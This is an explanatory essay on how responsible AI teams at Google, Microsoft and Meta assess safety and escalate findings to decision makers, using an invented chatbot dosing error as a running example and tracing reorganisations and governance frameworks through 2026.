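# Responsible AI teams in large technology companies: how they assess safety and how their findings reach decision makers

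## What responsible AI teams do and what escalation means

A responsible AI team works to find, assess and reduce the harms that its company's AI systems may cause. It writes rules for product teams, tests AI models before release, studies how they fail and watches for problems once the public is using them. Someone else usually decides whether a product launches, so the team's influence depends heavily on how its findings reach that person.

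The job is still new. *What We Know about Responsible AI Practices in Industry* (Deng, Balayn and colleagues, 2026) reviews 161 studies of people who do this work and finds a change around 2023. In the earlier studies, individual advocates did the work and improvised, and some employers told them to react to public scandals instead of looking for bias. In the later ones, companies employ specialists, run regular tests and set up oversight boards, but money and staff have lagged behind. More than 120 of the 161 papers describe responsible AI as a lower priority than building and shipping AI, and in many of them practitioners report pushback from leaders when the work would cost money or delay a launch. Nearly all of this evidence comes from interviews and surveys of practitioners. Only three of the papers report contextual inquiry, in which researchers watch people at work.

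### The kinds of team

*What does it mean to be a responsible AI practitioner* (Rismani and Moon, 2022) sorts the people in this field by occupation and lists the skills and duties of each. Sorting the groups by what they would do with a finding is more useful for following that finding through a company. In an invented example, a company is two weeks from launching a chatbot that answers health questions. A tester posing as a parent asks how much paracetamol to give a feverish toddler, and the chatbot gives a dose ten times too high.

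A policy office, such as Microsoft's Office of Responsible AI, writes the rules that products must meet and decides which products need a closer look. It may be the reason a health chatbot was tested with special care. Testing often involves red teaming, which means deliberately trying to make a system behave harmfully. Some red teams are central and independent, while others consist of the product's own engineers. Microsoft uses both and keeps its central team for high-risk products, according to its *G7 Hiroshima AI Process (HAIP) Transparency Report* (2025). The difference matters in the dose example because a tester from the product team who reports the problem could cause their own group to miss its deadline.

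Researchers would ask how often the error occurs and whether it affects other drugs, and might build a test to measure it. Trust and safety staff deal with abuse and complaints after release, so they would be the first to hear about the error if every tester missed it. Deng and colleagues found that some companies now use such user reports in their formal audits.

Severe-risk teams study what the most capable models could do in the wrong hands or on their own, such as helping to build a biological weapon or carrying out a major cyberattack. *Frontier AI developers need an internal audit function* (Schuett, 2023) described OpenAI's Preparedness team as responsible only for catastrophic risks, and Google DeepMind's Responsibility and Safety Council as mostly concerned with upholding the company's AI principles. The paracetamol answer could kill a child, but a severe-risk team would probably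 never hear about it because it could lie outside the team's remit.

Specialisation on this scale can make product managers less likely to act on responsible AI themselves. *Guardrails versus Gatekeepers* (2025), an interview study of product managers, found that some, usually at larger companies, did nothing about it because they believed another team was handling it. "I'm just trusting my colleagues have already approved this," one said. The health chatbot's product manager could easily assume that another team was handling doses.

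### From a finding to a decision

A finding is any information from an assessment, a monitor or an employee that may be relevant to whether a system is safe. The tenfold dose is a finding as soon as the tester sees it, even if nobody knows yet how common it is. If the test plan listed wrong medical doses among the harms to check, the tester knows where to record the finding and who will read it.

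Suppose, though, that the plan covered only self-harm and privacy, and the tester came across the dose while trying something outside the plan. The dose is then an unexpected finding, meaning that it falls outside the harms the assessors planned to look for. There may be no severity scale for it and no obvious person to tell. Companies cannot eliminate such findings through planning. Schuett notes that dangerous capabilities can emerge unpredictably and that testing for all of them is not feasible. The same is surely true of ordinary mistakes, which are far more numerous.

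Escalation means passing a finding to someone with more authority to act on it. That person can act only within their decision rights, which are the recognised powers to approve, delay, change or stop a release or a test. Different people usually hold different rights. In the chatbot's case, the tester and the test lead learn of the dose first. The engineers may fix it, perhaps by making the chatbot take doses from a checked table, but they probably cannot move the launch date, which other departments have planned around. The right to move it belongs to the head of the product or someone more senior.

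Suppose the engineers' fix reduces dangerous answers from one in 50 to one in 2,000. The risk that remains after safeguards is called residual risk, and somebody has to accept it if the release is to go ahead. That should be an executive who is responsible for the product and knows that one answer in 2,000 is still dangerous. If the engineers ship the fix without telling anyone about the remaining errors, they have in effect accepted the risk on the company's behalf without the authority to do so.

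A finding can also lose important detail as it is escalated. Each person who passes it on tends to shorten it, so "tells parents to give toddlers ten times the safe dose" may reach the executive as "some accuracy issues in health answers". The executive has then been told about the problem but does not know how serious it is.

### From advice to veto

A responsible AI team's objection to a launch can matter much more at one company than at another. The table lists four levels of power over a launch and what each would mean if the product head wanted to release the chatbot without fixing the dose error.

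| Power of the responsible AI team | What the product head must do | What happens to the objection |
|---|---|---|
| Advice | Nothing; asking is optional | The product head may ignore it or never hear it |
| Mandatory consultation | Ask for the team's view before launch | It goes on record, and the launch can proceed |
| Sign-off | Obtain the team's approval | The launch waits until the team says yes |
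| Veto | Stop if the team says no | The launch halts, provided the team speaks up in time |

Sign-off and veto, which people often confuse, differ in what happens when the responsible AI team does nothing. Under a sign-off rule, a launch can't proceed until the team approves it, so the product head has a strong reason to give the team the information it wants. A team with only a veto has to step in to stop a launch. It can block only what it has heard about, so a veto is of little use where escalation works badly.

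The name of a team or board doesn't reliably indicate what it does. According to *How to design an AI ethics board* (2023), an AI ethics board might advise the directors, support risk assessments, oversee model releases or take reports from whistleblowers, and its charter or bylaws normally specify which.

A responsible AI team's influence also depends on who can overrule it. *AI Behind Closed Doors* (2025), a primer on how companies govern the AI they use internally, recommends an independent board to decide such cases but concedes that the board's value depends on whether others can overrule or disband it. Its example is OpenAI. Few bodies in a company hold more formal power than its directors, yet OpenAI's directors had to resign after an outcry over their dismissal of the chief executive, Sam Altman, in 2023.

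Practitioners at a workshop described in *Where Responsible AI meets Reality* (Rakova et al., 2020) wanted people at many levels to have a veto, including individual employees with whistleblower protection, internal committees, investors and board members. They wanted any decision to stop to be final. This would have kept the chatbot off the market, but it would also let one mistaken objector block a sound product, and the proposal offers little help in distinguishing justified objections from mistaken ones.

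### The three lines model

Other industries, above all banking, have long had to decide how people who earn money from a risk should relate to people who check it. They usually use the three lines model, formerly called the "three lines of defence". *Three lines of defense against risks from AI* (Schuett, 2022) dates the model's origin to around the turn of the century and its wide adoption to the years after the 2007–2008 financial crisis. The Institute of Internal Auditors (IIA), a professional body, publishes the standard version.

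Operational teams form the first line. They own the risk because they run the activity that creates it. Specialists in areas such as risk, compliance and security form the second line. They provide expertise and monitor and challenge the operational teams. Internal audit is the third line. It is independent of management, checks whether everyone else is managing risk properly and reports to the board of directors.

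So the head of the chatbot product is responsible for the dose error, however many specialists have looked at it. A responsible AI reviewer would challenge the product head by asking whether one dangerous answer in 2,000 is tolerable, or whether tests in English show anything about the chatbot's answers in Spanish. Months later, auditors might check the file to see whether that objection reached the executive who accepted the risk.

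The board needs auditors because its outside directors work part-time and depend on what executives choose to tell them. In Schuett's account, a chief risk officer tells the board how much risk the company is running, and the head of audit tells it how far to trust that report. In *How frontier AI companies could implement an internal audit function*, Gomez, Buick and colleagues (2025) distinguish audits of a model's behaviour, which go out of date quickly, from audits of governance, which examine decision rights and escalation paths and stay valid for longer. They saw little evidence that outside checks on AI developers had yet covered governance.

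Responsible AI teams are hard to place when the model is applied to AI companies. Schuett's 2022 paper puts product managers and research leads in the first line and the risk management and legal departments in the second. Safety, ethics and policy teams could also join the second line, but Schuett says they rarely see themselves as responsible for managing risk and advises companies against giving them that role. Legal staff count as second line only if they have no decision power, and they belong to the first once they are responsible for ensuring compliance. By the same reasoning, a responsible AI team that gains the right to sign off launches becomes partly responsible for the risk it was supposed to question.

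The Three Lines Model identifies who should object, but the IIA's texts leave companies to decide whether a "challenge" is advice, a veto or something in between. The 2020 version describes second-line roles as "never fully independent from management", whatever their reporting lines. Auditors cannot fill the gap, because they may give advice only if they take on no decision-making authority (Mims, 2026, *The IIA Updates Its Statement of Position on the Three Lines Model*).

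The July 2026 version of the Three Lines Model, presented in the IIA's *Statements of Position*, is addressed mainly to boards and has not ended the argument. In *Is Risk Management a 2nd Line Function in the Updated Three Lines Model?*, the risk management commentator Norman Marks complains that the model's definition of the second line now fits half the company, and asks what board or executive decision the model would change. The lines also overlap in practice. The IIA's *New research highlights increased synergy between internal audit and risk management* reports that about 32% of audit leaders surveyed had some involvement in second-line work, which auditors are meant to check.

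No one knows how well the model works, either. In a 2015 survey of 14,518 internal auditors, 75% of those who had heard of the model said their organisation followed it. But Schuett found no good study of whether it reduces risk, and only some evidence in favour of internal audit on its own. Schuett also cites a criticism that applies directly to escalation, that specialists may not realise they see only what the product teams choose to show them. Schuett still thinks AI companies should adopt the model, mainly because some failures will go unnoticed if nobody has the job of looking for them. That seems right, but it is a better argument for having auditors than for any particular arrangement of lines.

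The EU's voluntary Code of Practice for general-purpose AI (text in the Future of Life Institute's *Safety & Security Chapter*) has made part of the scheme more definite by separating oversight, ownership, monitoring and assurance of risk. Under its standard arrangement for large companies, the executive who monitors risk must not also run research or product development. But the chapter covers only the most advanced models, and its drafters expected it to apply to 5 to 15 companies. It does not cover products such as the health chatbot, even when it covers the underlying model.

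Published company documents can lack detail on the same points. *Evaluating AI Providers' Frontier Safety Frameworks* (2025) gave Microsoft's framework for its most capable models 50% for internal audit and 0% for having people who can challenge management on risk, because the document mentions no such people. The scores apply only to the document, and Microsoft may well have such people.

### Three routes for a finding

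Most findings should go through the launch review, the meeting or procedure at which a company approves a model or product for release. The tester's dose is recorded in a written assessment with the other results, and the people with decision rights weigh it before the launch date. This process is slow and orderly, and it suits findings that turn up early and that the assessment already covers.

An incident alert is for a finding that cannot wait for a meeting. If the chatbot is already public and a parent reports the tenfold dose, somebody may need to switch off dosing answers within the hour. The first step is triage, sorting reports by seriousness to decide which get attention first. Microsoft says expert teams do this sorting. If a case warrants a response, specialists then assemble the right people and coordinate the work of finding the cause, fixing the problem and communicating about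 it.

The protected complaint is for an employee whose finding reached a decision maker but who thinks the decision was wrong. Here the product head has read about the dose and is launching anyway, so the tester needs a way around the product head and some assurance of keeping their job. Schuett suggests internal audit as the contact point because it does not report to management. The European code lists active internal reporting channels as a sign of a healthy risk culture, along with no retaliation against people who take well-founded concerns to the authorities. Whoever receives the complaint will not know at first who is right. The tester may have seen one bad answer that the engineers have since fixed, or the product head may have read only the shortened version.

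## Where Google has placed its responsibility teams

Google reorganised its responsibility teams five times between 2021 and 2026. Each move changed how close the teams were to the engineers who build the models, to the executives who can stop a launch, or to both. In 2024 Google moved its responsible AI researchers into Google DeepMind, its main AI laboratory, to be near the model builders. But in August 2026 it told staff that about 90 people would move from DeepMind to Global Affairs, the division that handles lobbying and public policy.

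### The AI Principles and their reviewers

Google published its AI Principles in June 2018, after thousands of employees protested against a Pentagon contract to analyse drone footage. The principles set out seven aims, such as avoiding unfair bias, and listed four kinds of technology Google would not build, including weapons and surveillance tools that violate international norms. The aims were too broad to settle most cases, so Google created three groups to apply them, as it explained in a December 2018 post.

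The Responsible Innovation team made the first assessment of each project and ran the process day to day. Jen Gennai founded it in 2018 after leading user research in Trust and Safety, the department that deals with abuse of Google's products, according to Google's *Jen Gennai, Director of Responsible Innovation*. The team included ethicists, social scientists, human rights specialists and lawyers, some of them part-time. Senior experts from across Alphabet, Google's parent company, supplied technical knowledge. A council of senior executives took the hardest cases, including any that affected several products.

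On paper, this gave reviewers a short route to the top of the company when most people doing such work elsewhere were still improvising. Their access to models was weaker because it depended on the product teams. Google wrote in *An update on our work in responsible innovation* (2022) that a team "can request" an AI Principles review before launch. A review could end in approval, approval with conditions or refusal. If a new application might affect several product areas, the Advanced Technology Review Council, a group of senior research, product and business leaders, made the final decision. The power to refuse approval is close to a sign-off, but reviewers may have had it only over teams that requested a review. Google did not explain in the post what happened to a team that launched without one.

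In the first six months, the reviewers completed more than 100 reviews. They approved most projects but turned some down. Google changed how it presented some research on lip-reading software to make the technology's limits clear, and it held back a general-purpose facial recognition service until it had worked through the policy questions.

Google had also promised a group of outside advisers. In March 2019 it appointed the Advanced Technology External Advisory Council, then dissolved it about a week later after employees objected to one member, the president of the conservative Heritage Foundation. Reviewers still consulted outside experts about particular projects, but every body with a formal role in reviews was now internal.

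### The departures of Timnit Gebru and Margaret Mitchell

The Ethical AI group was in a different part of the company, Google Research, where its members studied how AI systems fail and published papers about it. The computer scientists Timnit Gebru and Margaret Mitchell led the group and reported up to Jeff Dean, the head of Google's AI research. Group members worked alongside the people who built the models and could start a study without a request from a product team. But they had no regular role in launch decisions. They raised findings mainly by publishing them, which required their managers' permission.

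In autumn 2020 Gebru, Mitchell and several co-authors, including the linguist Emily Bender, wrote *On the Dangers of Stochastic Parrots*. They argued that ever larger language models use a great deal of energy and absorb prejudices from web text too vast for anyone to check. They also warned that readers mistake the models' fluent output for understanding. Google was building such models and already used one in Search. In November managers told Gebru to withdraw the paper or remove the Google employees' names from it.

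Gebru asked who had objected and on what grounds, and said she would agree on a leaving date if Google would not tell her. She also criticised the company's treatment of women and its diversity efforts in a message to an internal mailing list. In early December, Google told her it accepted her resignation with immediate effect. Gebru says she had not resigned and that Google fired her.

Dean gave the company's side in a message to staff. He wrote that the authors had given internal reviewers one day instead of the required two weeks, and that the paper left out relevant research, including work on making large models more efficient and less biased. Gebru's colleagues replied that reviewers routinely approved papers at shorter notice. More than 2,000 Google employees signed a letter of protest.

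The paper appeared at a peer-reviewed conference in March 2021, so reviewers with no stake in Google's business thought it good enough to publish. Dean's criticism may still have been fair, since a paper can pass peer review and leave out relevant work. The procedure is easier to judge. The managers who controlled publication belonged to the organisation that was building the technology, and they would not identify the objectors to the authors. Even if the objections were sound, the authors had no proper chance to answer them.

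Mitchell's departure followed from Gebru's. According to press reports, she used a script to search her work messages for evidence of how Google had treated Gebru. Google locked her account in January 2021 and dismissed her in February, saying that she had broken its code of conduct and security rules by copying confidential documents and other employees' private data. Both accounts could be true, since she could have broken the rules while looking for evidence of discrimination.

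Google's *2021 AI Principles Progress Update* (2021) lists what the company changed "after a prominent researcher left". Google revised its review of research papers to make it more consistent and transparent, appointed human resources specialists to look at certain sensitive exits, and more than doubled the team that works on keeping staff. By making the first two changes, Google in effect admitted that the procedure needed repair, but it did not say that it had been wrong about the paper.

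On 18 February 2021, the day before Mitchell's dismissal, Grant and Bass (2021) reported in *Google's A.I. ethics team saga takes another turn* that Google had put its responsible AI teams under a single executive, Marian Croak, to try to steady them. Croak was a vice president of engineering with a distinguished record as a software engineer, according to *Google Overhauls Ethical AI Team*, an item in the DeepLearning.AI newsletter. She outranked both Gebru and Mitchell, so the ethics researchers probably gained a better hearing among executives. Their access to models changed little. The top of their management line also stayed the same, because the new centre remained in Google Research and Croak reported to Dean.

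### Two groups with different powers

For the next three years Google had two responsibility groups, and Croak and Gennai both signed *Responsible AI*, Google's review of 2022. Croak's researchers knew more about how models fail but had less say than Gennai's reviewers over what launched. If one of Croak's researchers found that a model gave dangerous medical advice, the finding had to reach Gennai's team or a sympathetic product manager before it could delay a launch.

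In 2022 Google enlarged Responsible Innovation and moved it into the Office of Compliance and Integrity, which serves the whole company. Google's stated aim was "more centralized governance" across all product areas (*2022 AI Principles Progress Update*, 2022). A central compliance office has standing with executives, but it is organizationally distant from the engineers. The team partly made up for this with volunteers. By the end of the year 423 employees in 98 offices, up from 75 a year earlier, were spending up to a day a week looking for fairness and human rights problems in Google's products. But they needed their managers' approval to take part, and some of those managers presumably had launches to protect. Sixteen executives from ten product areas also took a course on the principles.

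The same report describes in detail how Google held back Imagen, a model that generates pictures from written descriptions. The AI Principles reviewers saw that people could use it to make deepfakes, pornography and images of violence, so Google blocked it from drawing people, even in internal trials. Employees who tried it were disappointed, because rival models had no such block. Researchers then generated 20,000 synthetic faces and showed that an existing classifier could pick out the photorealistic ones. Google relaxed the rule as a result and allowed people without realistic faces. It still did not release Imagen to the public, partly because the model tended to draw people with lighter skin and to match professions to Western gender stereotypes.

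This is Google's account of its own good conduct, but it is believable because the company admits to a restriction that its staff disliked and its competitors did not have. Reviewers recognised the danger, but Google did not say who decided to impose the restriction or whether the reviewers could have insisted on it if the researchers had refused.

Gennai's team sat outside the product groups, but it was not consistently more cautious than the people inside them. In 2022, Gennai was one of the two leaders who rejected an engineer's claim that the chatbot LaMDA was sentient. Gizmodo, citing a Bloomberg investigation, reported that Gennai was also among those who overruled staff who wanted to hold back the Bard chatbot in 2023.

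### The 2023 merger and the 2024 moves

In April 2023 Google merged Brain, the AI group in Google Research, with DeepMind, a London laboratory it had bought in 2014. Demis Hassabis, DeepMind's co-founder, became head of the combined Google DeepMind. In its announcement, Google said the new unit would help it build more capable systems "more safely and responsibly". But the responsible AI work stayed outside the unit, as Fortune (2023) reported, and Dean moved out of management. Croak's researchers stayed where they were, but they lost access to model builders because many of those around them moved to Google DeepMind.

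Google broke up Responsible Innovation at the start of 2024. Wired reported that January that about nine-tenths of the team's roughly 30 people had moved to Trust and Safety and the rest had stayed in compliance. Trust and Safety handles abuse after launch, so the move should have brought reviewers closer to user complaints. Gennai, who founded the team and had taken its cases to executives since 2018, had stepped down as director. Some of Wired's sources did not know who would now carry out AI Principles reviews.

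In April, Sundar Pichai, chief executive of Google and Alphabet, announced in a note to staff, *Building for our AI future*, that the Responsible AI teams in Google Research would join Google DeepMind to be "closer to where the models are built and scaled". Trust and Safety, which had taken in the other responsibility teams, would invest more in testing. Pichai expected the two moves to clarify who was responsible for what and to speed up the flow of information between models, products and users.

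The division of labour was sensible. In the case of the health chatbot's paracetamol error, DeepMind's researchers could study whether the underlying model gets doses wrong in general, and Trust and Safety could test the chatbot that parents would use. By February 2026 Trust and Safety had come to represent the work in public, and its vice president, Laurie Richardson, signed the foreword to the company's annual report on responsible AI.

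But Pichai also wanted to speed the company up. The note opened with a promise to improve "velocity and execution", and he presented the responsible AI moves as part of that wider effort. A safety researcher who sits near the model builders can warn them earlier, but also works to their timetable and under their boss. Hassabis was now responsible both for building Gemini, Google's main family of models, and for the people who studied its harms, much as Dean had been responsible for language models and for Gebru's group in 2020.

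### The councils above the teams

The teams do the testing, but councils of senior people have made or influenced many of the decisions. Google has created several of these councils since 2018, and it is hard to tell from outside the company which ones still meet.

| Body | Who sits on it | Decides or advises | Standing in 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Advanced Technology External Advisory Council | Outside experts | Advises | Dissolved in 2019 |
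| Advanced Technology Review Council | Senior research, product and business leaders | Decides on applications that affect several product areas | Unclear; absent from Google's 2026 list of forums |
| Responsibility and Safety Council | Google DeepMind staff, with two executives as co-chairs | Mostly advises, with some power to approve plans for severe risks | Unclear; absent from the same list |
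| AGI Futures Council | Google's senior management and members of Alphabet's board | Advises | Active in February 2026 |

The Responsibility and Safety Council belongs to Google DeepMind, which has described it as a long-standing internal group that reviews research, projects and collaborations against the AI Principles and advises the teams behind them. Its co-chairs were Lila Ibrahim, then chief operating officer, and Helen King, the vice president of responsibility. Google's Frontier Safety Framework sets Critical Capability Levels, the levels of ability at which a model could pose severe risk without safeguards. The February 2025 version listed the council among several bodies that might approve Google's response when a model came near such a level, but did not specify which of them would decide a given case.

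Google's *Progress Report* (2026), published in February, names DeepMind's Launch Review forum as the body that approves model releases, and its passage on governance forums does not mention the Responsibility and Safety Council. The omission does not prove that Google has abolished the council, which may still examine research projects or advise the forum. But older descriptions of the council's role, including Schuett's from 2023, may be out of date.

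The standard that such councils apply also changed in February 2025, when Google rewrote its AI Principles and dropped the list of technologies it would not build. A reviewer who objects to a weapons project can no longer cite a flat prohibition, as one could in 2019, and has to argue that the harm outweighs the benefit, which is a harder case to win against a senior colleague.

The AGI Futures Council has the most powerful members but the least involvement in individual launches. (AGI, artificial general intelligence, usually means AI that matches people across most mental tasks.) The council advises Alphabet's board and Google's management on the long-term opportunities and risks of AGI, including technical safety priorities and international standards. Board members sit on it, so in principle directors could learn about safety problems there. However, they would do so alongside the executives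 whose work they are supposed to oversee, and Google's description doesn't mention a way for testers to bring findings to the council. It would be poorly suited to handling a specific error, such as a wrong dose of paracetamol, or an alarming result from a model due out next month.

### The 2026 move to Global Affairs

DeepMind's leadership changed first. Pichai and Hassabis's *The next chapter of our AI momentum*, two messages to staff that Google published on 5 August 2026, announced that Hassabis was giving up the daily running of the laboratory to become its chair and Alphabet's chief scientist. Koray Kavukcuoglu, until then the chief technology officer, took over as a senior vice president who reports to Pichai. Three DeepMind engineers told Fortune (2026) that the laboratory was losing some of its independence from Google because it had no new chief executive. One called the change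 a "small step, but gradually continuing the trend."

Later that month the Wall Street Journal reported that DeepMind's AI responsibility team was moving to Global Affairs. Shopifreaks' *Google moves DeepMind's 90-person AI responsibility team* (2026) noted that the Journal's reporter, Erin Woo, had seen the internal email announcing the change. According to DIGITIMES's *Google moves AI safety team into global affairs in DeepMind overhaul* (2026), the team had about 90 members and the move was part of a wider reorganisation in early September.

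The team checks whether models could help someone make chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear weapons. It also studies how people behave with chatbots and how the conversations affect them psychologically.

Members of the team told their managers that the move would make their research less independent and leave them less able to detect threats. Blueprint for Free Speech's *Google shakeup sparks fears over AI safety*, which relays the Journal's account, explains why the staff worried about detecting threats. Outside DeepMind, they expected to see less of what the Gemini developers were doing, and without that knowledge they might not ask the right research questions. Some were alarmed enough to request transfers to research teams staying in DeepMind, but Google refused.

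The company denied that its safety programmes would suffer. It told the Journal in a statement that many teams across Google work on AI safety and that "bringing our AI responsibility teams closer together" would strengthen their ability to inform the safety of its models and products.

All these accounts come from a single newspaper report in which the staff are anonymous. "Some" of 90 people could mean five or fifty. Google defended the move instead of denying it, so the move is not in doubt. Its reason for refusing the transfers is less clear. Google may have wanted to keep the team whole, because a Global Affairs unit that had lost its best weapons specialists to DeepMind would have been worse at the job. But the people who asked to stay knew the work and thought they could do it better where they were.

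There appears to be no public account of how the arrangement has worked since September. Google seems not to have published the team's new reporting line or said which unreleased models its members can examine, and for how long before launch.

Those details affect a promise that Google had made weeks earlier. In July, Helen King told Axios (*Google bets that AI can stop bioweapons*, 2026) that the company would not launch a model that had reached a critical capability level without suitable safeguards. She said no model had yet reached that level, citing evaluations that Google runs throughout development. The promise depends on those evaluations, so Google could break it without realising if the people who test for biological risk get a model late or do not know that its developers have trained it on laboratory procedures.

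### Whether distance helps

The staff's argument about access is strong, particularly for unexpected findings. If a Gemini team decides in March to let a chatbot remember a user's moods between conversations, a researcher down the corridor may hear about it over lunch and start to wonder whether lonely users will become dependent on it. A researcher in another division may receive the finished model in June, with a list of its features and two weeks to test them. Google should give outside testers a right to early versions and design documents, but it would be hard to write a rule that covers what people learn by working together. Pichai evidently thought closeness mattered in 2024. In its 2026 statement, at least as the press quoted it, Google did not explain why closeness had come to matter less.

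There is also a reasonable case for moving the responsibility team out of DeepMind. Gebru and Mitchell worked close to the model builders, and both groups were under the same head. The three lines model and the EU's Code of Practice are both meant to avoid that arrangement by separating the people who monitor risk from those who build the product. The responsibility team's testers had the same boss as Gemini's developers when the team was in DeepMind, but they don't now that it is in Global Affairs. If their new boss backs them, testers who want to delay a launch no longer have to persuade the person in charge of it.

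The new boss has interests too. An executive responsible for a launch wants the tests to come out well and soon, while one responsible for lobbying has reason to dislike a damaging document at any time. If the team found that a chatbot made some teenagers more depressed, the Gemini developers would need to know, and so would any legislator drafting a bill on chatbots and children. Global Affairs would be responsible both for producing that finding and for arguing with the legislator. The pressure would probably affect test results less than decisions about whether to run a study at all or how plainly to write it up, which is a serious problem for a team whose job includes open-ended research.

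Wired reported in 2024 that the compliance office and Trust and Safety already belonged to Global Affairs. On that account, Google's statement about bringing its responsibility teams together was accurate, and responsibility staff had worked alongside lobbyists for some time. But those staff mainly reviewed products that other teams had largely built. The people who moved in 2026 study models that are still in development, so getting involved late would harm their work more.

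Google could have separated testers from developers without moving the testers out of the laboratory. Its technical reports on Gemini describe a group outside the model development team that runs tests for release decisions. Google could have strengthened that separation by giving the group's leader direct access to Alphabet's board. Instead, Google moved the team, which gained independence from the people who build the models but lost some access to the models and joined a division with its own reasons to prefer favorable findings.

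## How Microsoft, Meta and others organise the work

Microsoft places responsible AI staff across its product groups, and a central office writes the rules they apply. Meta broke up its central team in 2023 and now tests its most capable models inside the laboratory that builds them. Both companies more readily name the executives in charge than explain what anyone below them can stop.

### Microsoft, from the product groups up

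The lowest rank is the responsible AI champions, employees in the product groups who help colleagues follow the Responsible AI Standard, Microsoft's internal rules for building AI. The programme began in 2020, and the company has since added more specialised roles above the champions, according to Microsoft's *2025 Responsible AI Transparency Report*. Lead champions pass on updates and make sure teams follow the procedures. They work with a division lead, who runs the process across a division and keeps a corporate vice president informed. The vice president is responsible for the group's compliance and sits on the Responsible AI Council.

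If the health chatbot were a Microsoft product, the tester who saw the tenfold dose could tell a nearby champion, and the report could go from there to the division lead and the vice president. It would pass through only a few people, most of whom know each other. But they all work for the division that wants to launch the chatbot, and the vice president may have promised the launch date.

The Office of Responsible AI, led by Chief Responsible AI Officer Natasha Crampton, is outside that chain. The office defines the champions' and leads' duties, advises teams on the law and runs the Sensitive Uses review. It also drafts new policies with researchers, engineers and lawyers. A separate engineering team builds the tools that product teams need to comply. The office chooses policy subjects partly from the findings of red teams, pre-release reviews and incidents, so a finding that comes too late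 to affect one product can still change the rules for every later one.

In 2025 the office started an Emerging Technologies programme to give advice on capabilities that formal policy may not yet cover, such as AI systems that remember past conversations or operate a computer on their own. According to Microsoft's *Responsible AI Transparency Report 2026* (2026), more than 80 employees from over 30 teams then helped to rewrite the Standard. Such wide consultation probably makes the rules easier to follow. It also gives the people bound by them a say in how strict the rules are.

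Brad Smith, Microsoft's vice chair and president, and Kevin Scott, its chief technology officer, lead the Responsible AI Council. Its members are the vice presidents for engineering, sales and the other parts of the business, and it holds quarterly oversight meetings. In the year to June 2026 Microsoft reviewed nearly 2,500 generative AI products and features before release, or more than 600 per quarterly meeting. The Council can oversee the programme as a whole, but it could discuss only a tiny share of the launches.

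The board of directors sits above the Council. Crampton and other responsible AI leaders regularly meet its Environmental, Social, and Public Policy Committee to report progress and discuss strategy and risk. Directors therefore hear from people whose main job is not to ship products, an opportunity many boards lack. However, these people run the programme they are reporting on, and a progress report is not a natural place to raise a dispute over one chatbot.

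Microsoft has a separate process for its most capable models, set out in its *Frontier Governance Framework* (2026). The "Executive Officers" responsible for AI governance, or their delegates, make the final decision to deploy. They receive test results from before and after safeguards were applied, along with a written recommendation. Its writers must argue that the risk is now low or medium, that the model's benefits outweigh the remaining risk, and that the safeguards and documentation allow a secure release. The officers must also judge whether the writers made an honest attempt to find out what the model can do.

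That last duty is unusual and sensible, because an executive who reads only a summary can easily approve a weak test. But Microsoft does not name the officers in the framework or limit how far down they may delegate. If an officer delegated the decision to the head of the product, that person would be reviewing their own product.

### The end of Ethics and Society

Microsoft once had another central group, the Ethics and Society team, which helped designers and engineers apply the company's principles. At its peak in 2020, the team had about 30 members, including engineers, designers and philosophers. It invented a role-playing game, Judgment Call, in which product designers imagined the harm their work might do. Microsoft later laid off the team, as Platformer reported in *Microsoft just laid off one of its responsible AI teams*.

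In October 2022 a reorganisation cut the team to about seven. John Montgomery, a corporate vice president, told its members that pressure from Scott and from Satya Nadella, the chief executive, to get OpenAI's latest models to customers was "very very high". One employee asked Montgomery to reconsider. He refused, but said the team was "evolving" because more of the work would move into individual product teams. Most members moved elsewhere in the company. On 6 March 2023 Montgomery told the remaining members that Microsoft was eliminating the team as part of layoffs of 10,000 people.

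Platformer had a recording of the October meeting, so there is little doubt about what Montgomery said. Scott, whose urgency Montgomery described, also co-leads the Responsible AI Council, so one of its two leaders has a strong interest in speed when speed and caution conflict. Scott may still be a good choice, because nobody might act on the decisions of a council that didn't include the head of technology.

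Microsoft said that it still had its Office of Responsible AI and that, over six years, it had increased the number of people working on responsible AI there and in product teams. Platformer counted three groups at Microsoft still working on AI risks. But former members thought the company had lost people who could turn principles into design. One recalled that product staff would read the office's principles and say, "I don't know how this applies."

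The team's last big project shows how hard it can be to tell whether a finding had any effect. Testers found that Bing Image Creator, which generates pictures from written descriptions, could produce near-perfect imitations of an artist's work from little more than the artist's name. They proposed in a memo to block the names of living artists or sell an artist's real work beside the results. Employees said Microsoft did neither before launching the tool in test countries, but Microsoft said it had changed the tool before launch in response to the memo. Both accounts may be true, because Microsoft could have made changes other than the two proposed.

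### Meta's dispersal and its new laboratory

Meta took a similar step eight months later and gave a similar reason. Reuters' *Meta moves members of its Responsible AI team* (2023) reported in November that the company was splitting the team up among other groups, with most members going to generative AI and some to AI infrastructure. A spokesperson said Meta wanted them closer to the development of its core products and that they would keep working to prevent harm.

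This measure was milder than Microsoft's because the team's members kept their jobs. It is also harder to follow, because outsiders cannot tell whether people spread among hundreds of engineers still spend their time looking for harm.

Meta has since built another central function, this time for severe risks and inside the organisation that makes its models. In June 2025 it announced Meta Superintelligence Labs. Alexandr Wang, the former head of the data company Scale AI, became Chief AI Officer and reported to Meta's chief executive, Mark Zuckerberg. An organisation chart in Mann and Huang's *Meta Superintelligence Labs* shows nearly 30 people reporting directly to Wang in January 2026.

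Meta's Director of Alignment and Risk, who ranks below the Chief AI Officer, runs risk assessments, oversees safeguards and prepares the public reports on each model. Meta sets out these duties in its *Advanced AI Scaling Framework*. It announced the current version on 8 April 2026 in *Scaling How We Build and Test Our Most Advanced AI*. The Chief AI Officer must ensure that the director has enough staff, money and computing power to do this work well.

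The framework is less clear about who decides. In one passage, either the Chief AI Officer or the director may approve a model, ask for more tests or demand more safeguards. In another, deployment needs the Chief AI Officer's approval. If the second passage takes precedence, the director can argue against a launch but cannot prevent one.

Meta used this system for Muse Spark, released in 2026. Its *Muse Spark Safety & Preparedness Report* names the Chief AI Officer and the director as the key decision makers on the model's risk level. They consulted legal, policy, risk and compliance staff throughout. Testers examined unfinished versions at regular intervals and also used a version without safety training to see what the model could do when it did not refuse. They could not rule out that Muse Spark without safeguards would help someone make chemical or biological weapons, so Meta rated it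 "high risk". Meta then added safeguards and lowered the rating to "moderate or lower" before general release.

According to Meta, a finding reached the decision makers and changed the product. The finding was easy to escalate because the testers were looking for this specific danger and had a scale for rating it. Meta had also given early versions to a small percentage of users before the general release, after preliminary tests and with the chemical and biological safeguards on. The useful deadline for a warning was therefore earlier than the public launch.

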